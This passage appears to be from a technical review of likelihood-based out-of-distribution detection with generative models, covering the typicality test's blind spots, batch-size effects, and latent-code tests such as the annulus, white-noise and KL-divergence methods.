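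Samples from Q lie close to distance √(0.25 × 3,072) ≈ 27.7 from μ. They scatter in nearly all directions, almost at right angles to the line from the origin to μ, so Pythagoras' theorem gives their distance from the origin:

√(48² + 27.7²) ≈ 55.4 = √d.

Samples from the standard Gaussian lie at the same distance. The log-likelihood under p depends only on this distance, so samples from Q have the same average log-likelihood as samples from p. In the formula, KL(Q‖p) is about 2,129 nats and H(Q) − H(p) is about −2,129 nats, so they sum to zero.

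The test does even worse than guessing on this source. Negative log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 39.2 nats for ordinary inputs but only 25.9 for inputs from Q. A threshold with a false positive rate of 1% therefore flags only about one batch in 10,000 from Q, and increasing M doesn't change this because both spreads shrink at the same rate.

Yet the two distributions are easy to tell apart by other means, such as averaging a batch of two inputs coordinate by coordinate. The average lies about 39 from the origin for ordinary data, because independent deviations partly cancel, and about 52 for Q, because both inputs share the centre μ. The distance for ordinary data varies by only about 0.5, so even M = 2 is enough to distinguish them. The typicality test misses this difference because it converts each input to a single number before averaging.

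A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the likelihoods would eventually detect Q from its smaller spread. The test would fail only if the whole distribution of likelihoods matched, as nearly happens for PixelCNN with NotMNIST.

### The blind spot in practice

The recommended test takes its reference from the training data instead of from the model's entropy. If P is the source of the training data, the limit becomes

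ε̂ → | KL(Q‖p) + H(Q) − KL(P‖p) − H(P) |.

The low-likelihood rule requires the quantity inside the bars to be positive, while the typicality test requires only that it differ from zero. This is an improvement, but the test still misses a source when the two cross-entropies are equal. With this reference, it can also miss a source with slightly higher entropy than P if the model fits P badly enough.

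A source can go undetected even if its cross-entropy doesn't exactly match the training entropy. As batches grow, the threshold shrinks only to the gap between training and held-out data, which was about 166 nats for the 2018 Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Any source whose average negative log-likelihood is within 166 nats of the training entropy would therefore pass that model's test at every batch size. CIFAR images pass under the CelebA model for the same reason, since their average is closer to the training entropy than that of held-out faces.

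Someone can also deliberately alter data so that the test can't detect it. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) doubled the contrast of SVHN images, scored them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, and found that the histogram of their likelihoods coincided with that of CIFAR-10. They report that similar changes worked for almost every pair of datasets they tried, and the changes require no knowledge of the model's parameters.

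The entropy account predicts roughly the right amount of contrast. If pixel values were continuous, doubling them would raise a source's entropy by exactly one bit per dimension. SVHN averaged 2.389 bits per dimension in the 2018 experiment, so if the divergence stayed the same, doubling would raise that average to 3.389, close to the training average of 3.386. The match is partly luck, because real pixel values are rounded and limited to a fixed range, and the divergence probably changes too.

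*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* proposes to control for the entropy of the incoming data as well as that of the training data. One way is to subtract the log-likelihood from a second, more general model r, such as a model of backgrounds or an ordinary image compressor. The average over Q is then

average of log p(x) − log r(x) = KL(Q‖r) − KL(Q‖p),

and H(Q) has cancelled. This removes the particular coincidence that hides Q from the typicality test, but the result now depends on how well r fits the unfamiliar data. The paper offers no measurements of how much the entropy and the divergence each contribute for real images, because entropy is difficult to estimate in high dimensions.

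### The consistency claim

A test is consistent if its power approaches 100% as the sample grows. Nalisnick and colleagues state that their test is consistent unless the typical set of Q lies inside the typical set of the model. Their two supporting propositions are that ε̂ tends to zero for batches from the model and that it stays above zero for batches from any other source whose typical set isn't inside the model's.

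The invented Gaussians are a counterexample to the proposition about other sources. Suppose every input in a batch is the same point, 27.7 beyond μ on the line from the origin. That is exactly the usual distance from μ for samples from Q, so the average negative log-likelihood under Q equals H(Q), and the batch belongs to the typical set of Q for every M. But the point lies 75.7 from the origin instead of the usual 55.4, and its negative log-likelihood under p exceeds the model's entropy by about 1,330 nats, which puts the batch outside the model's typical set for any reasonable margin. The typical set of Q therefore isn't contained in that of p, even though ε̂ for samples from Q tends to zero.

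The proof assumes that the average of −log p over Q is close to H(p), and wrongly concludes that every sequence in the typical set of Q also belongs to the typical set of p. The law of large numbers supports only the conclusion that nearly all the sequences Q generates belong to the typical set of p. The typical set of Q also contains sequences that Q almost never generates, such as the repeated point above.

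The test with reference H(p) is consistent against Q exactly when KL(Q‖p) + H(Q) differs from H(p). It misses any source whose typical set lies inside the model's for every margin, but it also misses some sources that don't meet this 2019 condition. Nalisnick and colleagues were right that the test can miss more sources when the model has higher entropy, since it can miss a source only if the source's entropy is below the model's.

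The paper attributes the low detection rate on CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, which it says violates the condition for consistency. This explanation doesn't fit either version. Even if CIFAR-10 were a subset, the training data would lie inside the unfamiliar data, whereas the condition concerns unfamiliar data inside the model's typical set. A simpler explanation is that the average likelihoods of the two sets are close.

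### Batches that mix sources

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, say the main limitation of batch methods is the assumption that all inputs in a batch come from the same source, which they consider unrealistic for most practical applications.

Ordinary inputs dilute the shift that OOD inputs cause in the mean, but larger batches partly compensate because their thresholds are tighter. In the invented model with a training entropy of 7,000 nats, suppose inputs from Q are on average 3,000 nats too likely.

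| Batch size M | Threshold | Shift from each OOD input | OOD inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,318 | 3,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 733 | 300 | 3 |
| 25 | 464 | 120 | 4 |
| 100 | 232 | 30 | 8 |
| 400 | 116 | 7.5 | 16 |

The last column gives the number of out-of-distribution inputs at which the expected mean passes the threshold, so the test still misses many batches with that number. The required number grows with √M, while the required share falls from 30% at M = 10 to 4% at M = 400. Large batches therefore make it easier to detect a small but steady contamination, but harder to detect one stray input, which the same model would usually flag if the user tested it alone. When the test flags a mixed batch, it doesn't show which inputs are responsible.

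Opposite deviations can even cancel completely. Under the 2018 Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, a batch of 31 flat grey images and 7 images of random pixels averages 3.386 bits per dimension, which matches the training average to three decimal places. The typicality test would accept this batch although it contains no photographs. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the 38 likelihoods would easily reject it, because none of them is near the average.

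### Batch tests that keep more information

Some batch tests avoid the blind spot by using the relationships between inputs in a batch. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, Song, Song and Ermon (2019) use batch normalization, a common network layer that rescales its inputs to a standard mean and variance. During training, the layer calculates the mean and variance from the current batch, but afterwards it normally uses fixed values from the whole training set. Song and colleagues switched the layer back to its training behaviour when they scored new batches.

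This hardly affected the likelihood of ordinary data but greatly lowered that of unfamiliar data. For RealNVP, an earlier flow than Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, the score of CIFAR-10 test images rose from 3.48 to 3.51 bits per dimension, while SVHN's rose from 2.44 to 11.10.

Song and colleagues explain the effect with a small example. Suppose a feature takes the values −1 and +1 in the training data, so its variance is 1, but is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 in data from an unfamiliar source. If the layer normalizes with the fixed mean and variance from training, the feature stays near zero, where the model's Gaussian density is highest. If it uses the batch's own mean and variance, it stretches the feature to a variance of 1, and the likelihood falls. This drop therefore shows that the batch varies less than the training data.

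Song and colleagues report near-perfect detection with a related test, even for FashionMNIST against KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, although single inputs from the two datasets have nearly identical likelihoods. Their method requires a model with batch normalization layers, which standard Glow doesn't have.

Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the KL divergence directly, without the entropy term that can cancel it. An invertible map leaves the KL divergence between two distributions unchanged, and a flow maps its own distribution to a standard Gaussian. The divergence between Q and the model therefore equals the divergence between the latent codes of Q and that Gaussian. They estimate it by fitting a Gaussian to the batch's latent codes. In the invented example, the divergence is 2,129 nats for Q and zero for ordinary data. They report an AUROC near 100% on almost all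 their problems, including the images with altered contrast. They found the earlier state-of-the-art batch method no better than guessing on the hard pairs.

### Likelihoods from inside a probabilistic circuit

A more recent method also averages likelihoods, but it uses the many likelihoods computed within a probabilistic circuit, a generative model built from simple nodes. Input nodes hold distributions over single variables, product nodes multiply the likelihoods of separate groups of variables, and sum nodes take weighted averages. Each node gives the likelihood of part of the input, and the top node gives the likelihood of the whole.

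Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, collect the likelihoods from a selected set of nodes into a vector L(x). They average this vector over the batch and measure its distance from the expected vector under the model:

‖ (1/M) Σ L(xₘ) − E[L(x)] ‖.

For circuits with a suitable structure, they can calculate the expected vector and its covariance Σ exactly. This gives an approximate threshold without any held-out data:

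τ = √( tr(Σ)/M + (z/M) √(2 tr(Σ²)) ),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix and z is 1.645 for a false positive rate of 5%.

The distance is a pseudo-metric, so it can be zero for two different distributions. The test can therefore still miss a source, but only if the source matches the model's expected likelihood at every selected node. Users can also rank the nodes by their contribution to the distance. When the model had learned the digit 0 and the batch contained 8s, the highest-ranked nodes covered the centre of the image, where the extra stroke of the 8 lies.

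Bhumika and colleagues tested the method on five tabular datasets. They trained each circuit on one class and took OOD inputs from other classes. The table gives average results at a nominal false positive rate of 5%.

| Batch size M | OOD batches flagged: circuit distance | OOD batches flagged: typicality | False positives: circuit distance | False positives: typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 35% | 7% | 5% |
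| 100 | 99% | 61% | 9% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 85% | 18% | 75% |

At M = 200, the typicality test flagged 65% of OOD batches on average, with a standard deviation of 0.46 between pairs. That is close to the largest standard deviation possible for shares with that average, so the test must have flagged nearly every batch from some sources and almost none from others. This is what one would expect if some sources fell in the blind spot.

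The comparison is less favourable to the circuit method than the table suggests. Bhumika and colleagues ran the typicality test with a reference sampled from the model, the option that Nalisnick and colleagues had found inferior in 2019. This choice probably accounts for much of the 75% false positive rate. The size of the gain at small M is also uncertain, because their comparison of node types lists a detection rate of only 37% at M = 10 for input and sum nodes together, the combination they use in the main experiments.

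The circuit method takes its threshold entirely from the circuit, so a poorly fitted circuit can make the threshold wrong. On MNIST digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, the method flagged 18% of ordinary batches at M = 1,000. At the full 28 × 28 pixels, where digits generated by the circuit looked broken and noisy, it flagged 82%. So far the method handles only discrete data. Its advantage over the typicality test also depends on having several inputs. On single 7 × 7 digits, it detected 42% of OOD inputs, while the typicality test detected 62%.

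## Why is the test weak when there is only one input?

Most detectors have to judge each input separately. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues object to the 2019 batch test for this reason in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), and note that the test's performance drops noticeably as the batch shrinks to one. Researchers still run the test on single inputs (M = 1), which *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* calls "the most difficult scenario".

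### How power depends on the batch size

Suppose the negative log-likelihoods of ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of s nats, and those of an unfamiliar source have the same spread but a mean that differs by D nats. Batch means have a standard deviation of s/√M, so the threshold for 1% false positives shrinks to 2.576 s/√M, as before, but the expected deviation of an OOD batch stays at D. The power is therefore approximately

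power ≈ Φ( D√M/s − 2.576 ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for M gives

M ≈ ( (2.576 + z) s/D )²,

with z = 0 for 50% power, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. Half the shift requires four times the batch. A single input gives 90% power only if D is at least 3.86 standard deviations.

For a standard Gaussian in d = 3,072 dimensions, the negative log-likelihood of an input has a standard deviation of √(d/2), or about 39 nats. If a fault multiplies every coordinate by 1.01, ‖x‖² rises by 2.01% and the mean negative log-likelihood rises by about 31 nats, which is less than one standard deviation.

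| Batch size M | Threshold in nats | Power against a scaling of 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 4% |
| 5 | 45 | 21% |
| 10 | 32 | 47% |
| 25 | 20 | 91% |
| 50 | 14 | over 99% |

A scaling of 1.05 would give the test 90% power on one input. The origin's negative log-likelihood is 1,536 nats, or 39 standard deviations, from the entropy, so the test easily detects it. One input is enough to detect a large departure like this. A batch helps detect a small departure that all its members share, but no batch size helps if D is zero.

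The formula agrees roughly with the batch results of Nalisnick and colleagues. Their Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 flagged 42% of SVHN batches at M = 2, which implies a D of about 1.7 standard deviations. With that D, the formula predicts a power of about 18% at M = 1 and above 99% at M = 10, where they measured 100%. Their ImageNet model flagged 20% of CIFAR-10 batches at M = 10. From that result, the formula predicts 57% at M = 25, somewhat below the 74% they measured, and 2% at M = 1, barely more than the false positive rate. These extrapolations are rough because real sources differ in the spread of their likelihoods as well as the mean.

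### What makes a single point typical

A single point can be typical because its dimensions take the place of the repeated draws in a sequence. If the coordinates are independent, −log p(x) is a sum of d terms, one for each coordinate. Its standard deviation then grows like √d, while the gap between its mean and its value at the mode grows like d.

The argument works only in many dimensions. The negative log-likelihood at the centre of a d-dimensional standard Gaussian lies √(d/2) standard deviations from the entropy, which is 39 for d = 3,072 but only 2.2 for d = 10. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test can't flag even the centre until d exceeds about 16. Bishop's inputs in 1994 had 16 features, and Morningstar and colleagues suggest that the low dimension may explain why his one-sided rule worked.

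Pixels depend on one another, but this alone doesn't ruin the argument. Any density satisfies the chain rule

log p(x) = Σ log p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁),

so the log-likelihood is always a sum over dimensions, and what matters is whether the deviations of the terms cancel. They do for every Gaussian, however correlated its coordinates are. An invertible linear map turns a correlated Gaussian into a standard one and changes the log-likelihood only by a constant, so the standard deviation is still 39 nats.

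Mathematicians have extended this to log-concave densities, whose logarithm is a concave function. Such densities have a single peak and tails that fall at least exponentially. *Optimal Concentration of Information Content For Log-Concave Densities* (2015) shows that for any such density in d dimensions, the variance of −log p(x), called the varentropy, is at most d. In 3,072 dimensions the standard deviation therefore can't exceed about 55 nats, however the coordinates depend on each other.

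There is no reason to expect photographs to have a log-concave density, and *Dimensional behaviour of entropy and information* (2011) says that "in general, there is no reason" for −log p(x) to concentrate around the entropy. *Concentration of information content for convex measures* (2015) proves concentration for a wider class of densities, including some with much heavier tails, but its normalised bounds get worse in ways that depend on the dimension.

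Dependence does harm when all the pixels share a factor that varies from image to image. As an invented example, let each image be standard Gaussian noise multiplied by its own contrast c. After a few hundred pixels a good model can tell what c is, but every further pixel still adds log c to the negative log-likelihood. The total is approximately

−log p(x) ≈ d log c + (d/2)(1 + log 2π),

plus noise of about 39 nats. If log c has a standard deviation of 0.3 across images, the first term has a standard deviation of 3,072 × 0.3, or about 920 nats. This spread grows in proportion to d, so adding pixels doesn't make the likelihood more concentrated relative to its size.

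Real likelihoods look more like this example than like the Gaussian. Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.064 for the low-likelihood rule on SVHN under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. If both sets of likelihoods were normal with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.064 would put their means 2.15 standard deviations apart. The means differed by about 2,290 nats in the 2018 experiment, so the standard deviation would be roughly 1,060 nats, about 27 times the Gaussian's 39 nats. These figures come from two different Glow models, but even a large error would leave the standard deviation far above 39 nats.

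The shared factor is probably complexity. Morningstar and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 photographs that the single-input test wrongly ranked as most anomalous. They found that these had either uniform or noisy backgrounds, and were the photographs with the highest and lowest likelihoods. A plain blue sky is ordinary in CIFAR-10, but it moves an image's log-likelihood far from the average.

Morningstar and colleagues also prove a bound that separates the two sources of trouble. For a batch of M ordinary inputs from P, a model p and a margin ε around the entropy of P,

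Pr(batch falls outside the margin) ≤ ( KL(P‖p)² + Var[log p(x)]/M ) / ε².

The proof applies Markov's inequality to the squared deviation, which splits into a squared bias and a variance. Maximum-likelihood training reduces the squared bias but is not directly designed to reduce the variance. The variance becomes unimportant when the batch is large, but with a single input (M = 1) all of it remains.

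### AUROCs on single inputs

Morningstar and colleagues ran the test on single images. They trained five models on each dataset and applied every detection method to the same models. The table gives AUROCs for their Glow models.

| Training data | OOD inputs | Low-likelihood rule | Typicality, M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (32 × 32) | 0.794 | 0.754 |
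| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 |

The test largely corrects the well-known failure on SVHN, but it is close to guessing on CIFAR-100 and no better than guessing on upside-down photographs. When the model is trained on CelebA and CIFAR-10 is the out-of-distribution set, the test scores only 0.634, while density-of-states estimation, the paper's proposed method, scores at least 0.861.

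Even the AUROC of 0.634 may come more from a difference in spread than from a shift in the mean. If two normal distributions have the same mean and the OOD one is r times as wide, the AUROC of the absolute deviation is (2/π) arctan r, so 0.634 corresponds to r ≈ 1.5. Testing batches instead of single inputs doesn't amplify an advantage that comes from spread. This fits the earlier finding by Nalisnick and colleagues that CIFAR images deviated less than held-out faces when averaged over whole datasets.

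Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, repeated the single-input measurements with other models and then scored pairs of inputs. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Glow gave AUROCs of about 0.86, close to the 2020 result. PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, gave only 0.65 with one input and 0.77 with two. On CIFAR-100, PixelCNN++'s AUROC stayed near 0.55 with one input or two, as one would expect if the small advantage there came from a difference in spread.

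The result can also depend on training details that seem irrelevant. Bergamin and colleagues trained two Glow models on FashionMNIST with different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights. The models reached similar log-likelihoods on test data, so a user who checked only how well they fit ordinary data would not see the difference between them. But typicality had an AUROC of 0.699 on single MNIST digits with one model and 0.481 with the other. With two digits, the values were 0.853 and 0.619.

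Newer models have not removed the weakness. The 2026 continuous flow has an AUROC of 0.421 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, far below the 0.848 from 2020. It's hard to say how much of the drop comes from the model, because image preparation can also have a large effect on this pair. Bomatter and colleagues cite a different detector whose AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank the larger images instead of enlarging the smaller ones. Enlarging had added a blur that distinguished the two datasets.

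### The cost of a second threshold

For a model trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 images almost always have unusually low likelihoods rather than unusually high ones. The low-likelihood rule has an AUROC of 0.990 on this task and typicality has 0.970, so if we pair one image from each dataset, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rises from 1% to 3% with typicality. The extra errors come from ordinary house numbers with unusually high likelihoods, which get the lowest anomaly scores under the low-likelihood rule but high scores under typicality.

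Under a simple assumption, the cost depends only on A, the AUROC of the low-likelihood rule. Suppose the likelihoods of ordinary and OOD inputs are normal with equal spread. Write X for the deviation of a random OOD input from the ordinary mean and Y for that of a random ordinary input. Typicality orders the pair correctly if |X| > |Y|, which happens exactly when X − Y and X + Y have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, and each is positive with probability A when we measure deviations in negative log-likelihood. Therefore

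AUROC of typicality = A² + (1 − A)².

For the SVHN model, A = 0.990 gives 0.980, slightly above the measured 0.970. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, A = 0.914 gives 0.843, slightly below the measured 0.848. When A is close to 1, the share of wrongly ordered pairs roughly doubles. The benefit to the user is that the formula gives the same answer for A and 1 − A. For example, A = 0.064 gives 0.880, close to the measured 0.870.

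The loss of power is also modest at a fixed false positive rate. At a 1% rate, the threshold is 2.326 standard deviations for a one-sided test and 2.576 for a two-sided test. If OOD inputs are on average three standard deviations too unlikely, the one-sided test flags 75% of them and the two-sided test flags 66%. To detect a small shift with 90% power, the two-sided test needs a batch about 14% larger than the one-sided test does.

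Typicality's small losses on many pairs can still outweigh its few large gains, depending on how the results are counted. Across all the pairs in their comparison, Morningstar and colleagues report an average rank of 2.2 for the low-likelihood rule and 2.7 for typicality, where 1 is best, but they judge typicality more reliable. This seems right for someone who can't predict the unfamiliar data, since a loss of 0.02 in AUROC matters much less than an AUROC as low as 0.064.

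A second threshold, for unusually high likelihoods, is less worthwhile on data where reversals seldom occur, because it reduces the test's power somewhat and would rarely be the one that catches an anomaly. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested the low-likelihood rule with a simple flow on 47 tabular datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.8575, the highest of the 14 methods they compared. The rule fell below 0.5 on one dataset, yeast, but so did most of the other detectors, which suggests that the data were hard to separate by any method. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from images to tabular data's lower dimension, usually fewer than 100 features, and weaker correlation between features.

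### False alarms when OOD inputs are rare

An AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, and it includes thresholds that no user would choose. Under the same assumption of normal likelihoods with equal spread, the AUROC of 0.870 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN corresponds to a power of only about 31% at a false positive rate of 1%.

For an invented example, suppose a system with this detector receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD.

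| False positive rate | OOD inputs flagged | Ordinary inputs flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55 | 4,995 | 1% |
| 1% | 31 | 999 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 100 | 10% |

At a 1% false positive rate, 97 out of every 100 alarms are false, and the detector still misses 69 of the 100 OOD inputs. If 10,000 of the inputs were OOD instead of 100, the same detector, with the same AUROC and threshold, would give about 3,100 correct alarms and 900 false ones, so 78% of the alarms would be correct. A stricter threshold helps, but it is hard to set accurately because, with 5,000 validation images, the threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate depends on the five most extreme scores.

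Bergamin and colleagues propose controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are ordinary. They convert the scores of n inputs to p-values and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/n, where α is the false discovery rate the user will tolerate, and flags the first k inputs. The threshold therefore depends on how many p-values are small. They tested the method on merged test sets with many OOD inputs, using p-values that combined typicality with a second test. It worked well for models trained on FashionMNIST, but for models trained on CIFAR-10 it kept the rate below α only when α was large enough.

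The procedure can't make up for low power when OOD inputs are rare. In the invented example with α = 10%, the smallest p-value that 5,000 validation scores allow is about 0.0002, and the procedure flags nothing unless at least 200 inputs reach that minimum. Even if all 100 OOD inputs reached it, only about 20 ordinary ones would join them by chance, so the procedure would almost always flag nothing. More validation data would allow smaller p-values, but at a false positive rate of 0.01% the detector would catch only about 4 of the 100 OOD inputs and would also flag about 10 ordinary ones.

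## Does it help to run the test on a flow model's latent noise?

The typicality test reduces an image to one number, its log-likelihood. A normalizing flow also gives the noise code z = f(x) that it uses to calculate this number. The code has as many coordinates as the image has pixel values, and its intended distribution is a standard Gaussian, whose entropy has an exact formula. A user can test the code instead of the likelihood and check it for patterns that the likelihood doesn't reflect.

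### Distance from the Gaussian shell

Choi, Jang and Alemi tried the simplest test of this kind in *WAIC, but Why?*. Standard Gaussian noise in d dimensions lies close to a shell of radius √d around the origin, so their annulus test flags an input if the length of its code, ‖z‖, is far from √d. This is the typicality test for the noise distribution, because a code's negative log-density differs from the entropy by ½ | ‖z‖² − d |, as in the earlier Gaussian example. Near the shell, this difference is about √d · | ‖z‖ − √d |, so in 3,072 dimensions it is about 55 nats for a code one unit from the shell.

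The annulus test omits the volume term of the flow's log-likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues included a version of it among their 2019 baselines and set its threshold with the same bootstrap on validation data. The table shows the share of batches that each test flagged when the flow model was Glow.

| Glow trained on | Batches from | Annulus, M = 2 | Typicality, M = 2 | Annulus, M = 25 | Typicality, M = 25 |
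|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0% | 14% | 0% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 96% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 9% | 42% | 35% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 87% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 0% | 78% | 16% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 70% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The annulus test misses every batch of MNIST digits, which surprised Nalisnick and colleagues because the two tests are closely related. They suggested that the volume term may carry information the annulus test lacks. This would also fit the weak results on SVHN, since the volume term accounted for most of the extra likelihood of SVHN images in the 2018 experiments.

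Leaving out the volume term can also help. The annulus test flags nearly all pairs of NotMNIST letters, while the typicality test flags only 8%. The letters' latent codes clearly depart from the shell, so the volume term must either offset that departure in the total log-likelihood or vary enough to hide it.

### What the length of a code leaves out

A standard Gaussian has the same density at every point of the shell, so a test that uses only the density of z cannot tell one point of the shell from another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the five-dimensional vector [√5, 0, 0, 0, 0], which passes the annulus test because its length is √5, even though four of its coordinates are zero. In 3,072 dimensions, the equivalent vector has one coordinate of about 55.4, a value that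 a standard Gaussian sample would almost never contain.

Osada and colleagues found a real case among adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. The annulus test, using a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 0.511 on images from the Carlini–Wagner attack. They split each code into two parts, of 2,688 and 384 coordinates, and measured the length of each part separately. Both parts deviated from ordinary data, but the deviations cancelled in the total.

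Rescaling an OOD image's latent code can also move it onto the shell. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the codes of OOD images to length √d in a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, and the decoded images looked similar to the originals. This flow's shell therefore contains codes for recognisable OOD images, even though the flow is very unlikely to generate them.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the directions in which OOD codes lie. In all their experiments, the coordinates of OOD codes were more strongly correlated with one another than those of ordinary codes. The OOD codes therefore cluster in particular directions, and a random draw from a high-dimensional Gaussian almost never lands near a direction fixed in advance. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to a CIFAR-10 model's codes for NotMNIST letters and passed samples from it back through the model, they got blurred images in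 the style of NotMNIST.

### A white-noise test on residuals

If direction matters, a better test would check whether the coordinates of a code behave like independent draws. This requires a model that turns ordinary images into independent noise. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), Wang, Dai and colleagues thought this might be too much to ask of a model trained on limited data. They tested instead for white noise, a sequence of uncorrelated values with mean 0 and variance 1. This is a weaker requirement than independence, because uncorrelated values can still depend on one another.

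Their test treats an image as a sequence of d pixel values and predicts each value from those before it. Dividing the prediction errors by their usual spread gives the residuals T₁, …, T_d. If the predictions are the true conditional means, the residuals of ordinary images are white noise. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN++ can supply the predictions, and only its means have to be accurate, not its whole density. A version that takes less computation predicts each value by a weighted sum of the earlier ones. This is equivalent to fitting a multivariate Gaussian to the images and acts as a flow with a single linear layer.

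The next step is to estimate the correlation between residuals that are l positions apart:

ρ̂ₗ = (1/(d − l)) Σ Tₜ Tₜ₊ₗ.

The Box–Pierce statistic then adds up the squares over L chosen distances:

Q = d Σ ρ̂ₗ².

If the residuals are independent and Gaussian, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with L degrees of freedom. With ten distances, Q is about 10, with a standard deviation of 4.5. A correlation of 0.1 at one distance would add about 31 to Q when d = 3,072. Wang and colleagues used only distances that connect a pixel to those directly above and below it, because other distances mostly contribute noise. The user can set the threshold from the values of Q on ordinary images.

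Wang and colleagues constructed an example to show how this test differs from the annulus test. The first two residuals are a random point on a circle of radius √2, and that pair repeats until the sequence is full. The average squared residual is exactly 1 and the sequence's Euclidean norm is √d, so the annulus test accepts it. But residuals two positions apart are identical, which makes ρ̂₂ equal to 1 and Q very large.

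The table compares AUROCs for single images. The two-sided likelihood test measures how far an image's log-likelihood is from the median for ordinary images, so it is nearly the same as the typicality test at M = 1.

| Training data | OOD inputs | Autoregressive model: two-sided likelihood | Autoregressive model: white noise | Gaussian model: two-sided likelihood | Gaussian model: white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
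| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The white-noise test performs best in most cases, but the Gaussian model's success with it casts doubt on the benchmark. A Gaussian can represent only linear relations between pixels, not what an image depicts, yet it reaches 0.95 or more on SVHN with this test. Wang and colleagues concluded that these dataset pairs differ mostly in low-level texture, and that a good score on them is little evidence of sensitivity to content.

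Wang and colleagues therefore built harder comparisons. They removed every CIFAR-100 class that overlaps with CIFAR-10, which left images with different content but a similar origin. The white-noise test's score fell to 0.58 with the autoregressive model and 0.60 with the Gaussian. It recovered to 0.84 when they subtracted a VAE's reconstruction from each image and tested the remainder. On synthetic images that differed only modestly in content, the test no longer consistently beat the plain low-likelihood rule. They suggested that detectors may have to be designed for particular problems, with some prior knowledge of the likely outliers.

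### The divergence between a batch's codes and the noise

With a batch of inputs, the user can measure correlations between coordinates across images as well as within one. The KL-divergence test of Zhang and colleagues, which fits a Gaussian to the batch's codes, does this. If the fitted Gaussian has mean μ and covariance Σ, its divergence from the standard one is

KL = ½ ( tr Σ + ‖μ‖² − d ) − ½ log |Σ|.

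The sum tr Σ + ‖μ‖² is the average of ‖z‖² over the batch, so the first part of the formula measures the same deviation from the shell as the annulus test. The KL test adds the determinant of the covariance. The determinant shrinks when the codes vary too little or their coordinates are correlated, which increases the divergence. In the earlier invented example of a Gaussian source that goes undetected at every batch size, the first part is zero and the determinant term accounts for the whole divergence.

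If the codes of an unfamiliar source are not Gaussian, the formula gives a lower bound on the divergence, so a large value still means that the true divergence is large. Zhang and colleagues found that Gaussian codes are common among OOD data. For example, the codes of SVHN under a CIFAR-10 model did not depart significantly from multivariate normality (p = 0.25). Checking only whether a batch's codes are Gaussian would therefore miss SVHN, whereas the KL test also checks their mean and covariance.

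The method works less well on small batches. A covariance matrix estimated from 25 codes in 3,072 dimensions has a determinant of zero, so the formula no longer estimates the divergence, and Zhang and colleagues report that performance tends to decline at batch sizes such as five. To address this, they split each code into groups of coordinates and treat the groups as separate samples, which gives several samples even from a single image. This is valid if the codes are exactly standard Gaussian, because every group of coordinates is then standard Gaussian too.

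### Reconstruction error with a typicality penalty

Osada and colleagues use the whole code of a single image in a different way. They map the image to its code, map the code back, and measure how far the result is from the original. In theory, a flow is exactly invertible and the error is zero. In practice, the computer rounds every number, and the error satisfies

‖x − f⁻¹(f(x))‖ ≤ Lip(f⁻¹) ‖δ_z‖ + ‖δ_x‖,

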